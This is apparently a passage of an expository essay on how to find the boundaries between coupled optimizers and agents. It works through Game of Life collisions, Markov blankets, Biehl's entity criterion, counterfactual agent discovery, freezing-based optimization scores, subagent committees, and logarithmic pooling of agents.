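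Courtois also measures how self-contained a group is by its cohesiveness, the long-run probability that something which has stayed in the group until now will stay for one more step. For heat in either pair of cups, this is about 99.5 per cent. A system is nearly completely decomposable when every group's cohesiveness is close to 100 per cent. To use this measure, we must already know the groups, and finding them can take a lot of computation in a large system.

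Some links run mostly one way, like the link from a glider gun to the eater it fires at. Ando and Franklin Fisher extended the theorems to these cases, where the influence in one direction can be strong as long as the feedback is weak.

A system can be unstable even when the links between its groups are weak. Courtois applied the method to a time-sharing computer, which runs many users' programs at once by moving data between a small fast memory and a larger slow one. More waiting programs make the processor less efficient, which can increase the number waiting. He found that, depending on the load, random fluctuations in this number either die out or reinforce themselves. In the second case, the computer can start "thrashing", spending its time moving data instead of running programs.

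### Contact in the Game of Life

The idea of a weak link is hard to apply to the Game of Life, where a cell is either alive or dead and one extra cell can destroy a pattern. But we can put two optimizers in contact there and watch. Below, two eaters face each other with their nearest cells at distance 2:

```
step 0       step 1       step 2
OO.......    OO.......    OO.......
.O.......    .O.......    .O.......
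.O.O.....    .O.O.....    .O.OO....
..OO.....    ..OOO....    ..O......
.....OO..    ....OOO..    ......O..
.....O.O.    .....O.O.    ....OO.O.
.......O.    .......O.    .......O.
.......OO    .......OO    .......OO
```

Two dead cells between the eaters each have three live neighbours, so they come alive at step 1. At step 2, the overcrowded cells in the middle die and one new cell appears on each side. At step 3, both eaters are back as they were at step 0, and the cycle repeats.

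Each eater alone fixes the property "this region contains the eater and nothing else". When the two are in contact, they form an oscillator, so both achieve the property every third step but neither fixes it. If the lower eater were one column further to the right, the distance between them would be 3 and neither would ever change.

There is much more evidence about gliders. According to LifeWiki's *Collision*, two gliders can collide in 71 ways. Life Lexicon lists the results, ignoring reflections and rotations. The gliders meet at right angles in 38 of the collisions and head-on in the other 33. The most common result is an empty board, which follows 28 of the collisions. Six leave a block, three leave a blinker, and two leave a single glider. Another six are "dirty", meaning they leave several objects or a mess. The messiest leaves eight blinkers, four blocks, a beehive and a ship (another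 still life), and sends out four gliders.

We can't use this catalogue to work out how often two optimizers keep their targets, because gliders are not optimizing systems by Flint's test and have no targets. The catalogue also counts each kind of collision once, however often it would occur on a random board, so the counts are not probabilities.

The catalogue shows that the same two patterns can produce very different results depending on their alignment and timing. One right-angle collision in it produces an eater, so two things that are not optimizing systems can create one by colliding.

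Collisions with stationary objects vary in the same way. LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects* lists six results for a glider hitting a block, and none of them leaves only the block, in its original place. In one, the block moves two cells along one axis and one along the other, and in three, every cell dies. A glider hitting a blinker can leave a single block or start a reaction that takes 2,602 steps to settle. An eater is unusual because it repairs itself when hit in the right place.

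A complete catalogue is possible only for very small collisions. LifeWiki's *3-glider collision* explains that there are already infinitely many collisions with three gliders, because the first two can produce a new glider that travels any distance before it meets the third. A list compiled in late 2017 has 464,746 entries.

For messy reactions, the commenter's question has at least a statistical answer. When a chaotic reaction in the Game of Life settles, it leaves scattered still lifes and oscillators, which players call ash. Life Lexicon reports that random boards with between a quarter and half of their cells alive settle into ash in which about 2.9 per cent of cells are alive. If contact destroys both optimizers, the board may well settle into similar ash, whatever X and Y were. This is a guess, because the figure comes from random starting boards, not pairs of optimizers.

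The commenter's experiment would be small for two eaters alone on the board. Each eater fits in a four-by-four square, and they can affect each other only if some of their cells start within distance 2. That leaves 121 relative positions and eight relative orientations, so a program would have to run at most 968 starting boards.

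## Can statistics or interventions find the boundary between coupled optimizers?

In all these examples of contact, we knew beforehand which variables belonged to which optimizer. Someone with only a thermometer would have counted one optimizer in the room with two units. To find the boundary without that knowledge, we can look for statistical patterns in a record of the system's behavior, or we can change something in the system and compare the results.

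### Mutual information and Markov blankets

Two variables X and Y are statistically independent if p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values. Mutual information measures in bits how far they are from this:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Two separate fair coins have a mutual information of 0 bits, while a fair coin and a perfect record of how it landed have 1 bit.

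X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable B if p(x, y | b) = p(x | b)p(y | b) for every value b. For example, the two actors' illnesses are independent once we know whether the food was tainted.

Suppose three variables form a chain: X is a fair coin, B copies X correctly nine times out of ten, and Y copies B equally reliably. X and Y then agree 82 per cent of the time and have a mutual information of 0.32 bits. But once B is known, X gives no further information about Y, because the errors in copying B are independent of X. B is therefore a Markov blanket between X and Y, meaning a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside.

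*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to find a blanket for any variable in a causal network without loops. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In a long chain, these are the variable's two neighbours. The other causes are included because knowing a shared effect can link variables that were independent. For example, two fair coin tosses are independent, but anyone who learns that the coins landed the same way up can work out one from the other.

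The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle uses Markov blankets to separate living things from their surroundings. It sorts variables into external, internal, sensory and active ones, with the sensory and active variables forming the blanket. A cell's membrane is a standard example. According to the principle, the inside also behaves as if it were making inferences about the outside, but only the boundary matters for telling optimizers apart.

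### Blankets around things that optimize nothing

Having a blanket doesn't make something an optimizer. The chain of copies has one, but it has no target.

In the Game of Life, we can draw a blanket around any region. Suppose each cell starts alive or dead at random, independently of the others, and we record a ring two cells wide around the region at every step. A cell in the inner half of the ring has neighbours only in the region and the ring, and a cell in the outer half has neighbours only in the ring and the outside. The record therefore restricts the inside and the outside separately, so the two are independent given the record. A ring one cell wide would not generally be enough, because its cells have neighbours on both sides. Knowing their states could then make the inside and the outside dependent, just as learning that two coin flips match makes the flips dependent.

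Every region of the board has a blanket, whether it contains an eater, a block or nothing at all, and even if it cuts an eater in half. This weakens the possible reply that blankets only show where to divide a system, and that Flint's definition can then determine whether a piece optimizes. That reply would work if there were only a few blankets to check.

### Dependence that gets past the blanket

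A boundary can also fail to be a blanket even if no influence crosses it directly. Suppose two rooms open off a corridor. The corridor's temperature b fluctuates around its average, and the rooms' temperatures x and y follow it:

x′ = b − x + noise
y′ = b − y + noise
b′ = −b + noise.

The three noise terms are independent and equally strong. The rooms have no effect on each other or on the corridor. In the long run, the two rooms' temperatures have a correlation of 0.33. If we know the corridor's present temperature, the correlation falls only to 0.2, because both rooms' temperatures still depend on how warm the corridor was earlier. The rooms' temperatures are independent only if we know the corridor's whole history.

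Aguilera and colleagues studied this problem in linear systems with weak links and equally strong, independent noise on every variable. They assumed that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the sensory and active variables. In such a system, an internal variable x and an external variable y are independent given the blanket if one entry of the inverse covariance matrix is zero. With one sensory variable s and one active variable a, that entry is approximately

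−(C_ys C_xs + C_ya C_xa) / 4ς²,

where C_ys is the strength of the influence of s on y, the other C's have corresponding meanings, and ς² measures the noise. Each term multiplies two influences, so weak links leave very little dependence. If the corridor's influence on the rooms were a tenth as strong, the remaining correlation would be about 0.0025 instead of 0.2. But the entry is exactly zero only in special cases.

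The terms can cancel by chance. They are also absent if the influences run one way around a loop, or if two layers of variables separate the inside from the outside, but these arrangements generally give only an approximate blanket, which fails when the links are stronger. If every link is equally strong in both directions, the blanket is exact at any link strength, because the inverse covariance matrix is proportional to the matrix of links and so has a zero wherever a link is missing. Cups of tea exchange heat in this way, so with equal noise the middle cup in a row of three is an exact blanket between the other two. Aguilera and colleagues think this is a poor model of living things, whose exchanges with their surroundings are usually asymmetric.

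Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply to this criticism. They agree that a lack of direct links between the inside and the outside doesn't guarantee a blanket, and they work out when there is one if the long-run distribution is Gaussian. Their method splits the dynamics into a part that moves the system towards more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. Without direct links, there is a blanket exactly when a certain sum is zero. Each term in the sum is the circulating coupling between the outside and another variable, multiplied by that variable's statistical coupling to the inside. For nonlinear systems, they also consider whether the circulating coupling between two variables depends on a third, which can create further exceptions.

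Heins and Da Costa argue that how rare blankets are depends on which systems we expect to meet. If both kinds of coupling are local, most of the entries in a large system are zero, so the sum is very likely to be zero too. They leave for future work the question of whether realistic models are local in this way.

This argument is weakest near the boundary, where we need it most. Variables on either side of a boundary tend to link to the same variables between them, as the two rooms both link to the corridor. Because local links are not in random places, we can't assume that two sparse lists of numbers will probably have no nonzero entries in the same place, as we could if the places were random.

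Statistics can also miss an influence. The pair x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y − 2x spirals towards its target, and each variable strongly affects the other. If we add equal, independent noise to both equations, x and y are statistically independent at any one moment. The influence shows up only when we compare readings from different times. For example, the correlation between x now and y half a time unit later is about −0.51.

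### Biehl's patterns

A blanket made of a fixed set of variables also works poorly for things that move. A glider occupies different cells as it travels, and on another starting board those cells may never contain a glider. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) therefore looks for patterns spread over space and time rather than for sets of variables.

Biehl works with multivariate Markov chains. These are systems of several variables in which the present state determines the probabilities of the next one. Cellular automata are a special case. A spatiotemporal pattern specifies the values of some of the variables at some of the steps, such as "A is 0 at steps 0 and 1". For any way of dividing the pattern into parts, we can compare the probability of the whole with the product of the parts' probabilities:

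log₂ [p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)].

Biehl calls this specific local integration. A pattern counts as an entity if its complete local integration, the lowest value over all possible divisions, is positive. The idea is that every part of an entity makes the other parts more probable, just as half an organism is much rarer than a whole one.

Biehl tries the definition on two very small chains. The first consists of two binary variables, A and B, that never change and don't affect each other. If each starts at random, the pattern "A is 0 at steps 0 and 1" has a probability of 1/2, and so does each of its two parts. The score is log₂ [(1/2) / (1/4)], or 1 bit, so A's history is an entity, and so is B's. But the probability of both histories together is exactly the product of their separate probabilities. Dividing the combination into those two histories therefore gives a score of zero,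 so the combination is not an entity.

By Biehl's criterion, a tree and an independent rock are two things, not three. This differs from definitions based on basins and targets, under which two independent optimizers generally form a third.

The second chain has two variables with small interactions. The effect of such an interaction is easy to calculate in a similar case. Suppose A never changes, while B copies A with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise keeps its own value. These are the scores for patterns covering two consecutive steps:

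| Pattern | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| A stays at 0 | 1 |
| B stays at 0 | 0.93 |
| Both stay at 0 | 0.07 |
| A stays at 0, B stays at 1 | −0.08 |

The pair now barely qualifies as an entity when the two variables agree, and doesn't qualify when they disagree. Even a slight interaction can therefore create a joint entity, so comparing the entities' scores is more informative than counting them. Whether the pair is an entity also depends on how it happens to behave, which is strange for a boundary, but this dependence lets the criterion follow a glider.

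Biehl also proves that if a division of a system's complete history scores lower than every finer division, then each of its blocks is an entity. In the chain with no interaction, the division into A's history and B's history scores zero, and dividing either history further raises the score. The theorem therefore picks out the two variables without anyone having to specify them.

Considering whole histories also helps with collisions. Methods that pick out structures one step at a time then have to match them across steps. If two gliders collide and one glider comes out, such methods don't determine which of the original two it is, if either. Biehl notes the same problem in Friston's use of Markov blankets, at least as Friston had formulated it then.

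Applying the criterion requires a search that Biehl considers infeasible in large systems without major approximations. The criterion also doesn't refer to targets, and soap bubbles satisfy it. The thesis proposes definitions of action and perception but leaves goals for later. Like the Markov blanket, the criterion identifies candidate optimizers but doesn't show which of them optimize.

### Information carried forward

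Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues had earlier proposed a criterion based on time in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014). In their account, an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future, unlike an arbitrary collection. They want to infer individuals from measurements rather than assume them, and they allow one individual to be nested inside another.

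An aggregate can meet this criterion by degrees, because information is a quantity. A bit that starts out random and never changes carries 1 bit of information to the next step. One that flips with probability 0.1 at each step carries 0.53 bits, and one that is randomized again at every step carries none.

Unlike the set of possible end states, the criterion can detect the interaction between the two lamps that swap states at every step. If both start at random, a lamp's current state gives no information about its own next state, but the pair's current state gives 2 bits about the pair's next state. So only the pair is an individual over one step.

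Used alone, though, the criterion favours things that don't optimize. A system that goes from 1,024 possible states to 1 retains no information about where it started, while the idle system beside it, with 2²⁰ states, retains all 20 bits. A tree does carry information forward, such as the genes that determine what it grows into. But measuring that information would require comparing trees with different genes, which a single basin with a single target doesn't include.

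### Would the system adapt?

A record of a system's behaviour doesn't show what the system would have done if its actions had had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a test on this counterfactual, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that exactly fits a pipe may be ideal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

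The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left.

The model's ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be.

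Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and can learn from earlier ones. If an experimenter moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the intervention changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse cannot adapt. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese to the left in 90 per cent of rounds, the intervention changes a mechanism, and the mouse will learn to choose left. The mouse will also learn to choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice starts to carry the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

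The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on both of the other mechanisms, which makes its choice a decision. Its position is not a decision, because the ice stays just as slippery when the cheese moves.

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. One algorithm uses the results of interventions to draw a graph of how the ordinary variables and their mechanisms depend on each other. Another uses the arrows between the mechanisms to identify the decisions and the utilities, which are the quantities the decisions are chosen to optimize. It then produces a game graph, where colours show which agent each decision and utility belongs to.

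The authors criticize Flint's definition for leaving open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. They doubt that retargetability can answer this, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. For example, altering the mouse's brain or the ice can change where the mouse ends up. *The ground of optimization* leaves the question open on purpose, but the criticism matters for counting the agents in a system, because that requires saying which decisions belong together.

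### One agent or two?

When there is more than one decision, checking whether a decision rule responds to a change isn't enough to find the boundary between optimizers. Suppose two shops sell similar goods. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first sells 10 − 2p₁ + p₂ items a day and the second sells 10 − 2p₂ + p₁. If the shops have separate owners and the first shop's costs rise, it raises its price, which brings the second shop more customers and leads it to raise its price too. The second price therefore responds to the first shop's costs, even though those costs affect the second owner's profit only through the first shop's price. If one owner sets both prices to maximize total profit, the second price doesn't change. When an item costs each shop 2, this owner's best price is 6 in both shops, and when the first shop's cost rises to 3, the best prices are 6.50 and 6.

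A better test is to keep the first shop's price fixed and change only its costs. In this example, the first shop charges 5 and each item costs the second shop 2. If the second shop has its own owner, the price that maximizes its profit is 4.75, whatever the first shop's costs are. If one person owns both shops and wants to maximize their total profit, the best price for the second shop is 5.50 when an item costs the first shop 2, but 5.25 when it costs 3. A high price in the second shop sends customers to the first, which is worth less to the owner when the first shop earns less on each sale.

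An arrow between mechanisms in the graph represents an influence that remains when all the other mechanisms are fixed. With one owner, each price depends directly on both shops' costs, so the two decisions serve the same total profit. With two owners, each price depends directly only on its own shop's costs.

But many optimizing systems fail this test. A thermostat, for example, would keep switching on the heater when the room was cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have made it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. They likewise say that a trained policy that no longer changes is usually not an agent, but that the policy together with its training process is.

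So the test doesn't divide the two units in the room into two agents unless we include the people who designed them. If the same team designed both, it isn't obvious that the test would find two agents even then. The test also requires a list of variables and a way to set each variable and mechanism, so someone must already have divided the world into variables.

### Free or frozen

An easier test for a thermostat is to prevent it from responding and see whether the room recovers less well. This takes three runs of the same system. The first is the original. In the second, we make a small change to an earlier variable p and let everything respond. In the third, we make the same change, but the suspected optimizer A is frozen, which means that it repeats exactly what it did in the first run. We then compare how much of the change reaches a later variable f in the second and third runs:

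Op(A; p, f) = −log |(∂f/∂p with A free) / (∂f/∂p with A frozen)|.

The score is in nats if it uses natural logarithms. It is positive if A reduces the effect of the change, zero if A makes no difference and negative if A amplifies the effect.

Suppose a thermostat reads the difference between the room's temperature R and the desired 25 degrees, and each step changes the room in proportion to the previous reading T:

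T(t + 1) = R(t) − 25
R(t + 1) = R(t) − kT(t).

The room starts at 35 degrees, with T at 10 and k at 0.01. The second run starts very slightly warmer. After 100 steps, about 37 per cent of the extra warmth remains. If the thermostat is frozen, it supplies the same heating and cooling as in the original run, so all the extra warmth remains. The thermostat's score is therefore about 1 nat. If k is 0.02, 13 per cent remains with the thermostat unfrozen, and the score is about 2 nats.

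A rock in the room scores zero because freezing it changes nothing, so the comparison avoids the problem of idle parts. It also excludes changes that would have happened anyway, such as heat loss through the walls.

The test detects both of the units set to 22 and 18 degrees, because each gets a positive score. If their strengths are a and b, a disturbance to the room's temperature shrinks at rate a + b when both units are free and at rate b when the first is frozen. After a time t, the first unit's score is therefore a·t, and by the same reasoning the second's is b·t.

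But the test measures the contribution of whichever part we choose to freeze, so it doesn't show where one unit ends and the other begins. If we freeze both units at once, they score (a + b)t, the same as a single unit of strength a + b. If we could freeze half of a unit, that half would get half of the unit's score.

Interactions can also produce scores that are hard to interpret. In the pair x′ = −x + 0.5y and y′ = −y + 0.5x, about 12% of a change in x remains after three units of time if y is free, but only 5% remains if y is frozen. So y gets a negative score of about −0.86 nats, even though the pair is an optimizing system.

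In the pair that spirals towards its target, the change in x is momentarily zero after about 0.79 units of time, and y's score is then infinite. The scores are also the same in both directions, so if y counts as an optimizer acting on x, x counts equally as one acting on y, and the test can't be used to tell which one is steering.

The score can also mislead for real heaters, because their power is limited. Suppose a unit can change the room's temperature by at most one degree per unit of time, and runs at full power unless the room is within one degree of its 25-degree setting. When the room is far from 25 degrees, the unit runs at full power whether or not we make the room slightly warmer. The temperature then changes at the same rate in both runs, with and without the added warmth, so the unit scores zero even though it is heating or cooling the room as fast as it can.

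We can partly solve this by considering a wide range of starting temperatures instead of a small change to one. If the room can start anywhere from 5 to 45 degrees, then after ten units of time it is between 15 and 35. The unit has narrowed the range from 40 degrees to 20. With half the power, it would narrow the range by only 10 degrees. This matches the ordinary meaning of a heater's strength, although it requires a way to compare differences at the start with differences at the end. We can use degrees for temperature, but not every system has an obvious equivalent.

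### Identical records

The amount of influence also matters when we look for a boundary. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) shows this with two cellular automata in which a pattern moves to the right. Each cell stores several bits. Under one rule, a cell copies all the bits of its left-hand neighbour, while under the other it copies only whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even.

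The pattern uses only cell states that the second rule leaves unchanged, so it moves the same way in both automata. An intervention on the pattern can also affect the same places later under both rules, so a list of which interventions have an effect would not distinguish the two systems. But if the pattern has three cells of eight bits each, 24 bits of information about an intervention arrive under the first rule and only 3 under the second.

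Doubrovinski therefore combines interventions with a measure of information. The test replaces the contents of one region with each possible alternative and measures how much information another region later contains about the replacement. The regions count as separated if that amount is close to zero for at least three quarters of the replacements.

This test can disagree with every statistical test. In another of Doubrovinski's examples, each cell stores two bits. The first bits in cells 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0, 1, cells 10, 11 and 12 contain an exact copy, and all the other bits are 0. Under the first rule, nothing ever changes. Under the second rule, the first bits stay where they are, while the second bits move one cell to the right at each step. Since all the second bits are 0, the system stays exactly as it started under this rule too.

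The two systems' records are identical, so any statistical test must give the same result for both. If we change the second bit of cell 1 to a 1, the two systems behave differently. Under the first rule, the 1 stays in cell 1 forever and doesn't affect the copy, so the two copies are separate. Under the second rule, it reaches cell 11 after ten steps, so the two copies are linked.

The copies only persist, so they are not optimizers, but the same thing can happen with optimizers. Suppose a cable between two heaters switches off the second if the first overheats. If the first never overheats during a winter, that winter's record would look the same as one from two heaters without a cable.

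The disagreement depends on what the record contains. If it contained many runs of the second automaton, each with random starting values for the second bits, the bits around the first pattern would be correlated with those around its copy ten steps later, and a statistical test would detect the link. But randomizing the starting bits is an intervention, and someone who can only watch the system can't do it.

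## When do several agents make up one agent?

Two agents can affect each other and have a joint target without making up one agent. A buyer and a seller affect each other constantly but are still two agents, so an intervention that reveals these effects doesn't show that they are one. A joint target doesn't show it either, because any two independent optimizers with lasting targets have one. For agents with preferences or beliefs, we can require more, for example that the group's choices fit together as a single agent's would, or that every member does at least as well in the group as alone.

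### Committees with vetoes

The usual model of a single agent is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. An agent with circular preferences doesn't fit this model and also wastes money. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. After three swaps they have the tea they started with and three pence less.

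Wentworth (2019) points out in *Why Subagents?* that preferences can leave some options unranked without being circular. Suppose two people share a pizza and change its toppings only if neither objects. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Together they will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But if the pizza has only one topping, they won't swap it for the other, because one of them would object. They aren't indifferent between the two toppings, since an indifferent agent would make a free swap in either direction. No series of swaps can leave the pair back where it started at a loss, because they accept no change that makes either of them worse off.

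Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't go in circles, as long as the number of outcomes is finite. For any two outcomes that the agent doesn't rank, one complete ranking that agrees with all its preferences puts the first higher, and another puts the second higher. If each of these rankings belongs to a committee member, the members all agree exactly where the agent has a preference. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is 2 for the pizza example and 1 for an agent that ranks everything.

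But the order dimension is only the minimum number of members. We could add a third member who wants as many toppings as possible, and the committee would behave exactly as before, because this member would approve every change that the other two approve. Gaps can also come from a lack of information or computing power, even when there is no committee. So we can't determine how many agents a system contains from its choices alone.

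Gaps in a system's preferences appear naturally when it has an internal state that outsiders can't see. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly between these two states, so there is no preference between them.

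Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among traders. Different sequences of trades enrich different traders, so the market as a whole can end up holding different assets at the same prices. Traders will never spontaneously give each other their wealth, so the market always "prefers" its current distribution. The market is hard to exploit, but in general it has no utility function. Wentworth suggested that a committee of internal agents might also be a better model of human behaviour than a single utility function. The argument covers only choices without uncertainty, and Wentworth left open the extension to uncertain outcomes.

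### A contract that fills the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, present an argument, which Wentworth credits to Nate Soares, that the members of such a committee have a reason to make a contract that removes the gaps. Their example is again a pizza, which John and David share. The numbers are utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
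| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David have a pizza. A few times, someone offers to replace it with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair doesn't rank anchovy against either of the other toppings.

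We can't treat these gaps as ties. Anchovy would need the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make mushroom and pepperoni equal, even though one is preferred to the other. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when an agent prefers one outcome to another and doesn't rank a third against either. The pizza preferences in the earlier essay aren't strongly incomplete. Giving pepperoni and mushroom the same number there causes no contradiction, so that committee already has a utility function if equal numbers can mean "no preference".

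John and David can both do better by giving up some vetoes. If John stops blocking the switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops blocking the switch from anchovy to pepperoni, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps. But one concession could matter more often than the other. So when they sign the agreement, they randomly select which vetoes each gives up, using probabilities that leave them with anchovy exactly as often as before.

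Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The probabilities balance if John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 7/9.

| Final topping | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
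| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The only change is that 4.8 per cent of outcomes move from mushroom to pepperoni, which John and David both prefer. Each gains 0.048 units of utility on average. If David loses his veto, the pair now ranks all five toppings. If he keeps it, the pair still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but it ranks both above mushroom, so treating them as tied does no harm. Either way, the pair now behaves like a single agent with one utility function.

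The general argument has the same form. Raising one probability makes the third outcome more frequent and raising the other makes it less frequent, so some combination of the two leaves its frequency unchanged. A committee with strongly incomplete preferences can therefore always improve on them. Without strong incompleteness, we can sort the outcomes into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a consistent order between groups. Numbering the groups in that order gives a utility function. The members therefore have a reason to renegotiate any preferences that lack a utility function.

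Wentworth and Lorell present this as a non-rigorous sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David must agree about which offers to expect, or there may be no probabilities that seem fair to both, though bets or insurance might solve this. They also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they planned ahead when trading, they might accept an unwanted mushroom pizza so they can swap it later with a vegetarian who has sausage. The value of each topping would then depend on how many offers were left, and the contract would have to cover whole policies instead of fixed rankings.

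The contract must also be binding and easy to negotiate. If each of them lost more than 0.048 units by negotiating it, they would do better to keep their vetoes. Critics also reply that an agent can avoid wasteful plans without filling the gaps in its preferences. It can compare whole plans in advance and reject any plan it considers worse than another. In the pizza example, this would rule out always using the vetoes, because the contract only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni. The agent could still leave anchovy and pepperoni unranked.

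Most economists think real markets don't behave like a single utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell reply that someone could then earn money by arranging the missing contracts. They wrote the essay after Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. That proposal would be risky if such systems tend to complete their preferences.

### Pooling agents

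*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) studies when every member of a group gains from belonging to it. In its model, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. The distribution represents both what the agent predicts and what it wants. For example, an agent that likes cats assigns a high probability to stroking one, and acts to make that happen. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience that treats goals as predictions.

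To combine agents P₁ to Pₙ, we give them weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to one. The linear pool averages the probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).

This amounts to choosing a member at random, with the weights as probabilities, and letting that member decide. The logarithmic pool instead multiplies the probabilities, with the weights as exponents:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the results add up to one. Here a member can come close to vetoing an outcome by giving it a very small probability.

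If two agents with equal weights have distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), their linear pool is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). Dividing the products √0.06, √0.09 and √0.06 by their sum gives the logarithmic pool, which is about (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). The middle outcome has the highest probability in the logarithmic pool, although neither agent likes it best, and neither strongly opposes it.

This looks like a sensible compromise, but we still have to check whether the agents gain from it. Lee and colleagues take the utility of an outcome to be the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives it. They chose this because training a language model raises the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to real text. An agent's welfare gap is its average utility under the pool minus its average utility under its own distribution:

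Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

A group is unanimously compositional if no member's gap is negative, and strictly so if every gap is positive. In the example, both agents have a gap of about −0.43 with the logarithmic pool and −0.45 with the linear one, using natural logarithms. Both would be better off alone, so they don't form a compositional group.

Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the two agents rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Any weight given to one moves probability towards outcomes that the other values less. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, there are groups of that size that no positive weights can combine to every member's benefit.

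### When members can gain

We can rewrite the welfare gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the pool differs from the agent's own distribution and is never negative. An agent can therefore gain only if the pool is less spread out than its own distribution.

This rules out the linear pool, which averages the members' distributions. The pool's entropy is at least the weighted average of the members' entropies, so the members can't all have more entropy than the pool. At least one member therefore loses, unless all the members are identical, in which case none gains.

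The logarithmic pool can't benefit two different agents either if there are only two outcomes. If an agent gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log[xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)].

An agent that favours an outcome gains when the pool gives that outcome a higher probability than the agent did. But the pool's probability always lies between the two agents' probabilities. If they give the same outcome 0.6 and 0.9, the equal-weight pool gives it about 0.79, so the less confident agent gains and the more confident one loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

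With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can benefit all their members. Suppose the agents are (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) and (0.89, 0.01, 0.10). They have the same favourite, and each has a second choice that the other nearly rules out. The logarithmic pool reduces both second choices and makes the favourite more likely. The table compares this pair with the earlier one:

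| Members | Logarithmic pool | Gap for each | Linear pool | Gap for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) | −0.43 | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | −0.45 |
| (0.89, 0.10, 0.01), (0.89, 0.01, 0.10) | (0.934, 0.033, 0.033) | +0.04 | (0.89, 0.055, 0.055) | −0.10 |

However, an agent can gain by this test without a partner. The agent with distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would gain 0.39 if the first outcome always happened. A positive gap shows that the pool is more decisive in the agent's favour than the agent is alone, which isn't quite the same as a benefit from cooperation.

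The impossibility results also depend on linking utility to probability. Lee and colleagues first consider agents whose utilities can be anything. Suppose three agents each give a different outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other two outcomes 0.05 each. Each agent wants only the outcome that the next agent makes likely, going around in a circle. Alone, each gets what it wants 5 per cent of the time. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives every outcome a probability of one third, so all three agents gain. The same construction works with two agents and two outcomes.

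### Factoring one agent into many

We can also reverse the pooling and split one agent into several. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent is the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, none of which is the same as the original. This requires at least two possible outcomes, because with only one outcome there is only one distribution.

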